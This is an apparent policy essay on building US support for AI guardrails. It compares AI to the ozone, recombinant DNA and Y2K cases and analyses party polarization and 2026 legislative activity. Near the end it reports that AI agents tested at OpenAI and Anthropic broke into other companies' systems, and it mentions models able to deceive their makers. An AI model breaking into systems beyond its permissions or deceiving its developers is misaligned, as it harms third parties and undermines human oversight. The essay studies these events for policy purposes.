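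American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, while the argument was still going on. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and so endanger the public, which meant the agency didn't first have to show that anyone had been harmed. In 1978 the EPA used another law to ban CFCs in all but essential aerosols, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95%.

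Sunstein argues that the public responded so readily because people can easily picture skin cancer and giving up spray cans is hardly a sacrifice. Europe's experience supports the view that public concern mattered. European governments had the same science, but most settled for voluntary codes. Their voters were mostly indifferent, and Imperial Chemical Industries, a large British producer, had influence with its government.

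American support then weakened, much as Downs's account of fading attention would predict. President Ronald Reagan's administration was wary of new restrictions, and in 1982 members of its negotiating team indicated that they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 had they known what they knew now. But the ban survived, and manufacturers had little to gain from repeal because they had already switched to other propellants. From 1983 the administration even asked other countries to adopt the same ban, which would cost Americans almost nothing.

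### What took the place of victims

In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, an agreement to share information and monitor CFCs. Two months later, a paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the convention made fast action possible because it had already given a United Nations agency the power to start negotiations on binding limits.

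Negotiators could point to yearly measurements of the ozone loss over Antarctica and to newspaper maps of a "hole" that had grown to the size of the United States by 1987. Nobody could name a person it had harmed, and scientists didn't yet agree on its cause. E&E News' *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate* quotes David Fahey, who flew a research aircraft into the hole in 1987, recalling several competing theories.

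Industry was also divided by then. DuPont had made progress on substitutes and in 1986 supported an international freeze on CFCs, while European producers resisted. Sunstein thinks the company's motives remain unclear but suggests some likely ones: CFCs weren't especially profitable, its reputation was at stake, and a worldwide limit would create a worldwide market for its substitutes. Although DuPont could accept a rule that also bound its competitors, a spokesman still denied in 1986, according to Environmental History's *This Day in History*, that there was any crisis demanding "unilateral regulation."

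Estimates of costs and benefits helped win over the Reagan administration. The EPA estimated that the proposed treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring $3,575 billion in benefits through 2165, mostly by preventing skin cancer and cataracts. That is about $170 in benefits for every dollar spent. The agency expected about $65 per dollar even if the United States made the cuts alone. The President's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. Such long projections are easy to dispute, and the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good, but the benefits would still exceed the costs if the EPA's ratio were ten times too high.

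In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan to seek a freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals, then cuts of at least half, and eventually their near elimination. The Montreal Protocol, which countries agreed that September, required wealthy nations to cut CFCs by 50% by 1998. That figure was a compromise between the United States, which wanted a 95% cut, and Europe, which wanted only a freeze. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 on March 14, 1988, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*.

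Even then DuPont had not agreed to stop making CFCs, and its chairman refused a request from three senators that March. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a scientific panel then reported that ozone had also fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere, and within three weeks of the refusal DuPont announced that it would phase out production as substitutes became available. The timing suggests that DuPont changed its position because of the new measurement, which covered the hemisphere where most people live.

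The rules then got stricter with little further controversy. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. According to C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol*, the Senate ratified an amendment in September 2022 that limits some of the replacement gases because they warm the climate. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute doesn't accept the treaty as a success for precaution, and calls it "a cautionary tale" in *Doomsday Déjà vu*.

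The 1978 aerosol ban is better evidence for supporters of AI guardrails than the 1987 treaty, because the government had only a theory, some early research and a worried public when it imposed the ban. By the time of the treaty, the ozone layer was visibly damaged, even if no one could point to an injured person.

### The year 2000 problem

For decades, programmers stored years as two digits to save space. On January 1, 2000, a computer that read "00" as 1900 might miscalculate a pension, reject a credit card or stop working. The problem became known as Y2K.

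Both parties took the Year 2000 computer problem seriously. In 1996 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, asked for a study and urged President Bill Clinton to appoint someone to lead the repairs. In April 1998 the Senate voted unanimously to set up a special committee, according to that committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, chaired it, with Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, as vice chairman. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money. Government and business spent about $100 billion in the United States, according to the committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

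Congress also passed two laws, but neither required companies to fix anything. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited the liability of companies that shared information about the problem in good faith. The Y2K Act of July 1999 discouraged lawsuits over Y2K failures. Both laws reduced businesses' legal risks, which made them much easier to pass than guardrails. The Senate committee thought there was too little time for top-down regulation, except in industries such as finance that already had strong regulators.

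Companies had other reasons to act. Auditors demanded assurances about essential systems (Thomas, 2017), and the Securities and Exchange Commission took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness. A bank that did nothing would also have risked its own business.

Y2K caused hundreds of small failures. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed people twice, and a spy satellite system lost some of its function. Complaints about "media hype" began within hours, according to Scientific American. *20 Years Later, the Y2K bug seems like a joke* (Uenuma, 2019) says Y2K became a punch line within days, and argues that people could laugh only because others had worked to fix the problem. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* asked whether the whole thing had been "the biggest global con of all time."

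### Why prevention can look like a false alarm

When people prevent a disaster, they also remove the best evidence that it was coming. Many writers call this the prevention paradox. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had earlier used the phrase for something else, a public health measure that helps the population a lot but each person very little.)

A rough calculation shows that the quiet New Year was weak evidence against the Y2K danger. Someone might have thought Y2K was equally likely to be a grave danger or a false alarm, and that repairs had a 95% chance of averting a grave danger. A quiet New Year would then be 95% likely if the danger was grave and certain if it was a false alarm, so seeing one should lower the person's belief in the danger only from 50% to about 49% (0.95 ÷ 1.95). A quiet New Year in a country that had repaired nothing would be much stronger evidence. If that country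 had only a 20% chance of escaping a grave danger, the same person's belief should fall from 50% to about 17% (0.2 ÷ 1.2).

Y2K skeptics point to countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which seemed to have done little to prepare and had few problems. The economist John Quiggin makes the most serious version of this argument. He recalls in *Y2K* that governments had warned travelers to avoid Italy and Russia and had brought home non-essential embassy staff. He concludes in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the hundreds of billions spent worldwide was unproductive or misdirected.

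But these countries had made some preparations. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* found that the £1.6 million Italy's government was said to have spent covered only the running costs of its coordinating body. Software makers also sent repairs to customers around the world, so even people who made no preparations benefited, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out. According to the Senate committee, many countries caught up in the last two months of 1999 by using what others had learned. Some set their computers' clocks back or switched to working by hand.

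Some countries may also have hidden Y2K failures. On an official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, though reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. Bennett told the Senate that people abroad had been embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

These replies weaken the skeptics' comparison, but they don't show that all the money was well spent. If latecomers could manage with borrowed tools and manual work, some early starters probably paid too much. Experts also greatly overestimated one part of the danger. In late 1998, they expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests a year later put the figure at 0.001%.

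In *Y2K aftermath* (2000), Robin Guenier, who had worked on the problem in Britain, compared the spending on repairs to fire insurance. The comparison is fair, because insurance can be worth buying even if the house doesn't burn down, but it doesn't settle whether the repairs cost too much. Guenier thought the real risk had always been faulty date calculations in business systems, and that the media had invented expert predictions of falling planes and melting reactors. If he was right about the risk, the repairs probably prevented many failures in billing, payroll and banking, although no one can say how many. The Senate committee judged the expense justified, but it had promoted the effort.

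### When rules came first

| | Recombinant DNA | Ozone layer | Year 2000 problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | None, but some CFCs last a century or more | January 1, 2000 |
| Could people measure the danger? | Partly, by studying laboratory strains | Yes, especially after 1985 | Partly, by testing programs and chips |
| Cost to those who had to act | Delays and expensive laboratories | Small for aerosols; about $21 billion for the treaty, by the EPA's estimate | About $100 billion in the United States |
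| Type of rule | Conditions on federal grants | A ban, then a treaty with trade penalties | Protection from lawsuits; no general duty to repair |
| What remained after attention fell | Looser guidelines and a standing committee | A treaty that grew stricter | Newer computers, but no new regulator |

Who would gain from the spending mattered more to these results than the cost. Y2K was the most expensive for American business, yet it met little resistance. Companies that repaired their computers were protecting themselves, and DuPont could hope to sell substitutes. Biologists had less to gain from expensive laboratories, and they lobbied against a law once they thought the danger had shrunk.

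Officials could also act before the public lost interest. NIH could attach conditions to its grants, and the EPA could ban a product because of expected harm. Both sets of rules outlasted the period of greatest alarm because agencies kept administering them. The Senate's Y2K committee, by contrast, had an expiry date and closed on February 29, 2000.

These three cases, like a list of famous disasters, cannot show how often warnings work, since people remember them because they led to action. Europe's weak response to the ozone theory before 1985 shows that the same warning can succeed in one place and fail in another.

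### Where AI is similar and where it isn't

Some people worried about AI have deliberately followed the biologists' example. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, held a meeting at the Asilomar conference center that produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter that cited society's restraint on technologies such as human cloning as a precedent. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies did not stop.

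Part of the difference is money. The biologists who paused in 1974 depended mostly on public grants and had no products to sell. AI developers have paying customers, investors and rivals, and no federal agency can discipline them by withholding a grant. The biologists could also study one strain of bacteria for years and apply what they learned to most experiments. AI companies replace their models every few months, so there is much less time to study each one and apply the findings.

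From 1979, the guidelines included a procedure for changing the rules as evidence came in. The coalition could propose an AI law that does the same by stating which test results would allow regulators to relax a duty or require them to tighten it. Companies might find such a law easier to accept, and its supporters could treat a loosened duty as a sign that the law was working properly rather than as a defeat.

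The AI industry is divided over regulation, as CFC makers were. But nobody has a substitute for frontier models as DuPont did for CFCs, so a ban would take away a developer's main product. Testing and reporting requirements would burden developers far less, and in that respect are closer to the aerosol ban.

AI also lacks a single number like the thickness of the ozone layer. Tests can show that a model can find software flaws or deceive its makers, but experts disagree about how dangerous this is. Repeating the same independent tests on every new model would come closest to the ozone record, because it would show whether a dangerous ability was growing. Skeptics could still dispute what the trend meant, as DuPont did with ozone for years.

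The AI problem most like Y2K is the ability of models such as Mythos to find weaknesses in software. Companies have their own reasons to repair those weaknesses before attackers use them, and they can share the repairs. They have less reason to prevent harms that would fall mainly on other people, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. AI also has no fixed deadline, as Y2K did, to push people to act.

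The prevention paradox could hurt the coalition even if guardrails work, because voters rarely notice a harm that a safety test prevented. The Senate committee thought the full extent of Y2K failures would probably never be known, because companies had no incentive to report them. Three states now require AI incident reports, which could preserve some evidence of AI failures. The reports would be more persuasive if they were public and also covered dangers that developers caught in time.

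## What turns a shared concern into a party dispute?

A shared concern usually becomes a party dispute when party leaders take clear, opposing positions and their voters follow. Climate change divided Americans this way over about twenty years, and COVID-19 did so within months, even as it killed well over 100,000 Americans. AI has not yet split the parties as sharply, partly because Republican leaders still disagree with one another about it. But by 2021, some AI bills were already dividing state legislators along party lines.

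### How voters follow their leaders

Most people spend little time on politics and have weak opinions about new issues. Many of them rely on party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders about which side to take. This shortcut is reasonable if the leaders share their supporters' values and know more about the subject.

The political scientist John Zaller set out the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People have to hear a message before it can influence them, and they tend to reject messages that clash with their political loyalties if they know enough to notice the clash. The people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to share the leaders' view when leaders of both parties agree, whichever party they support, and they move furthest apart when the leaders disagree. In 1964, well-informed liberals and conservatives both tended to support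 the Vietnam War. By 1970, prominent liberals had turned against it, and well-informed liberals had turned with them.

When voters agree with their leaders, however, they may have chosen leaders who already shared their views. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to try to determine whether the views or the choice of leader came first. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. Many voters learned only during the campaign that Bush supported the idea and Al Gore opposed it. They then tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred, and few changed candidates over it.

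Many Republicans who tell pollsters they want guardrails may be in a similar position, because they have not heard that their party opposes guardrails. Some could change their minds when they find out, even if nothing about AI has changed.

People also respond to the other party's position. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments that randomly varied where the parties stood on a hypothetical trade agreement. Support fell when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it.

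The influence of party cues varies "dramatically from context to context" (Tappin and McKay, 2026, *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*). In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that conservatives doubted global warming largely because of what politicians and commentators said about it, but that their doubts about evolution had no such link to political news. Religious beliefs probably give people a firmer basis for an opinion than a party leader can. Some conservatives object to AI for religious reasons and others because they worry about their children, so these voters may be harder to sway than people who have only a vague sense that AI needs rules.

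### Climate change

In 1970 the Senate unanimously passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act, and only one member of the House opposed them. Congress expanded the act in 1990, with 89 senators in favor and a House vote of 401 to 25. Guber (2017) points out in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* that James Inhofe, then a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, cosponsored the 1990 bill. Polls from around that time show only small differences between Republicans and Democrats on global warming.

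In February 2015 Inhofe, by then chairman of the Senate's environment committee, threw a snowball across the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. A few weeks later, Gallup found that 89% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected global warming to happen within their lifetimes.

Guber's explanation is that support for environmental protection had always been "far wider than it was deep." The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Richard Gale had warned in 1974 that businesses would resist environmental rules once they saw the cost. Members of Congress from both parties had good reason to vote for the environment while the public was attentive. As attention faded, they had less reason to follow their voters and more to follow their party's allies. In the 1990s, conservatives fought the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, first over its economic cost and then over the science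 as well.

Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after President Bill Clinton's campaign for the Kyoto climate treaty in the fall of 1997. National opinion on climate change hardly moved, but the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans grew. Steady national averages on AI could hide a similar split.

In *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views of Global Warming, 2001–2010* (2011), Aaron McCright and Dunlap analyzed ten years of Gallup polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether global warming had already begun grew from roughly 10 points to about 40. Democrats with more education were more likely to accept the science and worry about it, while among Republicans education had less effect or the opposite effect. Zaller's theory predicts that educated people in the two parties will be further apart,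 because they hear more of what their leaders say. If ignorance had caused the disagreement, they should have been closer together.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that Democratic leaders may have unintentionally contributed more to Republican skepticism about climate change than Republican leaders and the fossil fuel industry, which are often blamed. They combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of what each party's leaders said about climate change in news coverage. Skepticism was most closely associated with statements from Democrats. According to Big Think's summary of the research, Republican skepticism rose after Democrats spoke up more often for climate science, while changes in skepticism did not predict what politicians said later. In an experiment with about 3,000 Americans, Merkley and Stecula found further evidence that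 hearing from the other party's leaders can provoke a backlash.

The order of events makes the argument more convincing but does not prove cause. A major climate bill could prompt speeches from Democrats and an industry advertising campaign in the same months, and the advertising, rather than the speeches, might change people's minds. The experiment's participants were also paid survey-takers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so they were not typical Americans.

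If Merkley and Stecula are right, Democrats could damage the coalition for AI guardrails by making guardrails a Democratic issue. Their winning control of Congress in 2026 makes this more likely, because a party in control can hardly pass a law without talking about it. The coalition would do better with Republicans such as Josh Hawley making the case to Republican voters. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland found support for this on climate change in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*. They showed 1,850 people the same appeals attributed to different sources, and the appeals could be more effective when attributed to Republican or military leaders.

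Support for AI guardrails is also widespread but not strong, and the rules would cost a rich industry money. But Republican politicians have fewer local reasons to defend AI companies than they had to defend fossil fuels, which support many jobs in states that vote Republican. The leading AI developers are mostly in California, and few Republican members of Congress represent their employees.

### COVID-19

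The parties began the COVID-19 pandemic fairly close together. In March 2020 the Senate approved a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0. But by July, Pew found that 85% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans considered the virus a major threat to the health of the US population. President Trump had been urging states to reopen since April, while many Democratic governors kept restrictions in place for longer.

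People's behavior also divided by party. Roberts and Utych (2021), in *Polarized social distancing*, found that residents of counties with Republican majorities spent more time away from home during the crisis. In the fall of 2021, about 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans told the health research group KFF that they had received a vaccine. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz matched death records to voter registrations in Florida and Ohio. They found that after vaccines became available to all adults, the rate of excess deaths (those above the normal number) was 43% higher among Republican voters than among Democratic voters.

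COVID-19 had killed about a million Americans by the spring of 2022, and it did not unite the parties. A serious AI harm, as defined here, could kill a few dozen people, so it might not unite them either.

Party cues and geography both contributed to the division. The virus reached large, mostly Democratic cities first, so many Republicans saw businesses close before they knew anyone who was ill. But the disagreement continued after the virus had spread everywhere, and leaders could not always control it. Trump's administration had paid for much of the work on the vaccines, yet in August 2021 a crowd at his rally in Alabama booed when he recommended getting one. Once a position becomes part of how a party's supporters see themselves, even the party's most popular leader may be unable to change it.

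COVID-19 rules closed schools and kept people from their jobs, while most proposed guardrails would put duties on a few companies. An AI disaster clearly caused by a company might therefore be less divisive than COVID-19 was. The difference would be smaller if the government responded by shutting down AI services that millions of people used at work.

### What divided state legislators

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) provides the best evidence on how AI itself can split the parties. In December 2021, the researchers emailed all 7,355 US state legislators. Only 129 offices (about 2%) responded, and the nonrespondents included legislators from California and Texas.

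The respondents largely agreed that AI was a problem. Almost all (96%) wanted careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about the method. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred a lighter approach, either informal government oversight (53%) or industry self-regulation (8%).

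The sample was small, with about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-point gap on formal regulation has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The survey could also have missed a real difference of 10 or 15 points on whether to start now. The 2% of legislators who answered the email are probably more interested in AI policy than the rest, and they all did so before ChatGPT existed.

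Jacobson and colleagues also studied five state laws, grouped into four cases, that put duties on people or companies using AI.

| Law | Vote | Main subject | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118 (2019) | Unanimous | Software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial | Open the software's records to public inspection |
| Illinois HB 2557 (2019) | Support from both parties | AI that reviews video job interviews | Tell applicants and get their consent |
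| Illinois HB 53 (2021) | A small group of Republicans opposed | Racial bias in hiring | Report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state |
| Colorado SB 169 (2021) | Party-line | Discrimination in insurance pricing | Test for discrimination and report the results |
| Colorado SB 113 (2022) | Republicans divided | Facial recognition by police and schools | Pause new purchases and follow interim rules |

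Researchers have identified four factors that can turn an AI bill into a party fight: how supporters define the problem, what the bill would require people to do, who lobbies for or against it, and which policy area it falls into.

Idaho's law nearly failed because people disagreed about what problem it should solve. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. A Republican opponent denied that such bias existed, and a representative of the state's defense lawyers called it speculative and argued that the existing cash bail system was the real injustice. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then shifted his emphasis to the software's secrecy, saying that the public at least needed "to see inside the black box." The bill narrowly got out of committee. Lawmakers dropped the bias requirement, and the full legislature passed the rest unanimously.

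In Illinois, the dispute followed a change in what the law required of employers. The 2019 law required little, and a Republican representative called it "a good, you know, personal protection bill." In 2021 lawmakers added a rule that employers relying only on AI to decide whom to interview in person had to report the race and ethnicity of the people who applied, got interviews and got jobs. Representative Wheeler, a Republican who supported the change, described it as "dipping our toe in the water." The rule had no means of enforcement, but some Republicans still considered it an unacceptable burden on small businesses.

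The two Colorado laws drew different groups of lobbyists. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the insurance bill or wanted major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the parties divided as expected. A year later, six academics supported the bill limiting facial recognition. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from the security industry and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

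Business can also push Republicans toward regulation. In Idaho, the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped write the bill because the software threatened its members' income. Older industries that stand to lose from AI, such as publishing or music, could play the same role in Congress.

The Colorado facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept it from becoming another argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping," meaning looking for the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance.

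Five laws are too few to separate the effects of the four triggers. Colorado's insurance bill involved race, a well-organized industry and an old argument about regulating business, and any of them might have produced the party-line vote. All five bills passed, so the study also leaves out any that party conflict killed. But the laws show that strictness alone can't explain the votes. A pause on buying facial recognition software is stricter than a reporting form with no enforcement, yet Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill supported it.

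Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus." Democrats may accept a disclosure law as a first step toward something stronger, while Republicans accept it because it imposes little burden and implies state approval of the technology. On this view, the coalition should begin to break up as the rules become stricter. Illinois's 2026 frontier law is evidence against this, because it added an annual outside audit and most Republican legislators still voted for it.

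### The same triggers in current disputes

Of the issues that could divide the parties, bias is the easiest for supporters of frontier rules to avoid. The main federal bills concern loss of control, weapons and attacks on infrastructure, which don't raise the parties' old dispute about race. Rules on AI in hiring, lending and insurance are much more likely to raise it. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump criticized a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" and suggested that it could force AI models to give false answers. A federal bill that combined frontier testing with discrimination rules might lose Republicans who would have voted for the testing alone, but leaving those rules out could lose the support of civil rights groups and some Democrats.

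Federal power divides the parties more directly. In the legislators' survey, Republicans were 31 points less likely than Democrats to support giving government more staff and expertise on AI. Republicans may therefore favor the FRONTIER Act's reliance on private auditors but object to letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model. Democrats may also hesitate to give that power to Trump's Commerce Secretary, as Republicans may with a later Democratic president's.

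Preemption of state AI laws has so far divided Republicans from one another at least as much as from Democrats. Trump's December order told officials to sue states over their AI laws and withhold money from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the order "clarified the ideological alignments" on AI. But Toscano and Stone's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Republican leaders had twice failed to insert preemption into must-pass bills. Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, later released her own federal AI proposal, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group. Republicans who want preemption therefore have to agree on what should replace the state laws.

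Arguments about China can lead Republicans to support or oppose AI testing. A politician who describes AI as a race will probably see testing as a delay. One who describes it as a weapon may want the government to know what each model can do, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have models tested for whether they could help foreign enemies. The Trump administration has mostly described AI as a race. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety," and spoke about opportunity instead.

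Companies can become party symbols too. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris Poll 100 was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also grew. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that the public images of AI companies had "all shifted to the right," except for Anthropic's.

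Many voters connect AI companies with Trump. In a survey described in Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026), 49% of registered voters thought Trump was following a pro-Big Tech agenda on AI. An advocacy group critical of the industry helped run the survey, so the wording may have encouraged that answer. If Democrats come to see AI companies as Trump's allies, they will have a partisan reason to support guardrails, and Republicans will have a partisan reason to oppose them.

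Anthropic is an exception. It angered the administration by refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In an earlier survey of state legislators by Jacobson and colleagues, 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits. Yet the gap between Democrats and Republicans in Anthropic's reputation was only 1 point in 2026. Either most voters had not followed the dispute, or Republicans did not hold it against the company. Anthropic pays for much of the campaigning in favor of guardrails, so Republicans who turned against the company might turn against the rules as well.

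### Jobs as a possible dividing line

Voters may split over who gains and who loses from AI. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's likely effects on prices, product quality and work. They grouped respondents statistically by patterns in their answers, not by age or income, and found four types of belief. A significant part of the public thought AI would harm consumers and replace workers rather than help them. These people preferred policies that delay job losses, while optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining.

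Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs already divided voters along existing party lines. They concluded that politicians could easily exploit the division, as Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. However, the survey was conducted at only one point in time, in two countries with different parties. A study of the same two countries, reported in Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, found support for retraining across party lines. Voters who disagree about slowing AI down may still support helping people who lose their jobs to it.

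The parties could disagree about AI's effect on jobs and still agree on safety tests for frontier models. The dispute might spread to those tests if one party campaigned against AI as a whole, because its voters would then take the same stance on AI in every debate about it.

### Experiments on AI and party cues

The most direct way to test how party cues affect support for AI rules would be to tell some people that Trump, or one of the parties, opposed a particular rule, tell others nothing, and compare the two groups' support for it. No results from such an experiment seem to have been published. Mitts and Raviv (2024) describe a similar design in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, in which they randomly varied both the content of messages about AI and who delivered them.

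Another experiment tested political arguments about AI that named no party. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

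The statements reduced disagreement because people who started out positive about AI responded more to the pessimistic statement, while those who started out negative responded more to the optimistic one. The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues think this may explain why politicians have been slow to campaign on AI, since talking about it does not reliably mobilize their supporters.

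Arguments about AI do not seem to polarize people by themselves. In a real campaign, though, voters know which party is speaking, and on climate change that knowledge accounted for much of the polarization.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with the investor Marc Andreessen's. But the statements made different points, so the survey doesn't show how much of the difference came from the speaker and how much from the argument.

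Trends in opinion are weaker evidence that party matters. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks American opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The project's author suggests that people may be more willing to back a powerful technology when their own party is in charge. Other things changed in those months, including AI itself, but they would have affected both parties. Trump gave Republicans a much clearer cue in September 2026 when he called AI fears a "hoax," and polls taken since then are a rough test of whether they follow it.

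### Why the parties may not split

A party can give its voters a clear cue only if its leaders mostly agree, and neither party's leaders do on AI. *AIPolitics 18*, a commentary by the political scientist Saunders (2026), sorts politicians, donors and activists into four camps. Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren are among the Democrats most hostile to the AI industry, while the investor Reid Hoffman is among those who favor it. Among Republicans, Hawley and Steve Bannon oppose Andreessen, Vance and David Sacks. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* similarly describes Trump siding with the industry while prominent supporters of his object.

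Republican voters do not clearly side with the president in this argument. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found Trump voters more optimistic about AI than Harris voters but still skeptical of letting the industry develop without safeguards. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the Trump administration's AI plan, told Politico that most Republican voters did not believe having no rules would be best. In December 2025 Navigator Research found that Republicans viewed AI more favorably than Democrats did, but that the parties differed less on AI than on most other issues.

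These divisions within the parties only partly support agreement between them. Saunders points out that the industry's critics in the two parties sound alike but want different things. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, tried to block mergers between technology companies, while Hawley has concentrated on ending the companies' protection from lawsuits over what users post. Critics who dislike the same companies may defeat a bill together and then fail to write one, much as the Senate rejected the moratorium without agreeing on a replacement.

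The divisions could also end quickly. Republicans were not united on climate change in 1990, and a presidential nominee with firm views can settle an argument inside a party. Saunders doubts that leaders have quite this much power. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz argued that once the parties had made their differences clear, voters sorted themselves into the party that fitted the opinions they already held. If AI follows that pattern, Republicans who distrust technology companies will still want guardrails whatever their president says, and some may look for candidates who agree. Lenz's evidence suggests that more of them would keep supporting the president and change their minds about AI.

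## What did the near misses of July 2026 change?

The near misses of July 2026 gave supporters of AI guardrails a stronger argument, but by early December they had not led to a binding federal rule. Congress became more active on AI in September, after current and former staff at two leading AI companies warned that the companies' products could threaten humanity. President Trump called the danger a hoax but later softened his position. Most Republican voters still wanted stricter regulation in October.

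These months are the closest test so far of whether the coalition can turn support into law without a serious harm. The test is messy because several events that could have changed people's minds happened within a few weeks of each other.

### A warning that no law required

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other companies' systems and did limited damage. OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that many people called it a "warning shot" because similar behavior in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

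OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the public about the incident. California's and New York's frontier AI laws require a company to report an incident only if it risks catastrophic harm. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI, told Booth that with a threshold this high, "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported." Alex Bores claimed that New York's law, as the legislature first passed it, would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

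The laws therefore don't cover most near misses, which is a serious weakness because near misses are the best evidence anyone is likely to get before a catastrophe. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. If OpenAI had kept quiet about this one too, supporters of guardrails might have had nothing to cite.

### Congress after the September warnings

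Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but they had published a draft in June, so the incident did not prompt it. Most of the new activity came seven weeks later. In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with fears about the existential risks of their own products. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes what members of Congress did over the following week:

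- Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, set about founding the Innovators Caucus, a House group for small AI businesses. One of its goals is to start work on a federal framework for regulating AI.
- Ted Lieu promoted the AI Kill Switch Act and privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House.
- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI systems. They argued that incidents of AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about how much damage such agents could do.

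Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced that bill a year earlier, so the incidents gave them a new argument for something they already wanted. The same is true of Lieu, Obernolte and Trahan. The caucus was new, but a caucus is only an informal group of like-minded members and cannot send a bill to the floor. Because this one speaks for small firms, it might help write rules they can accept, or it might argue for weak ones.

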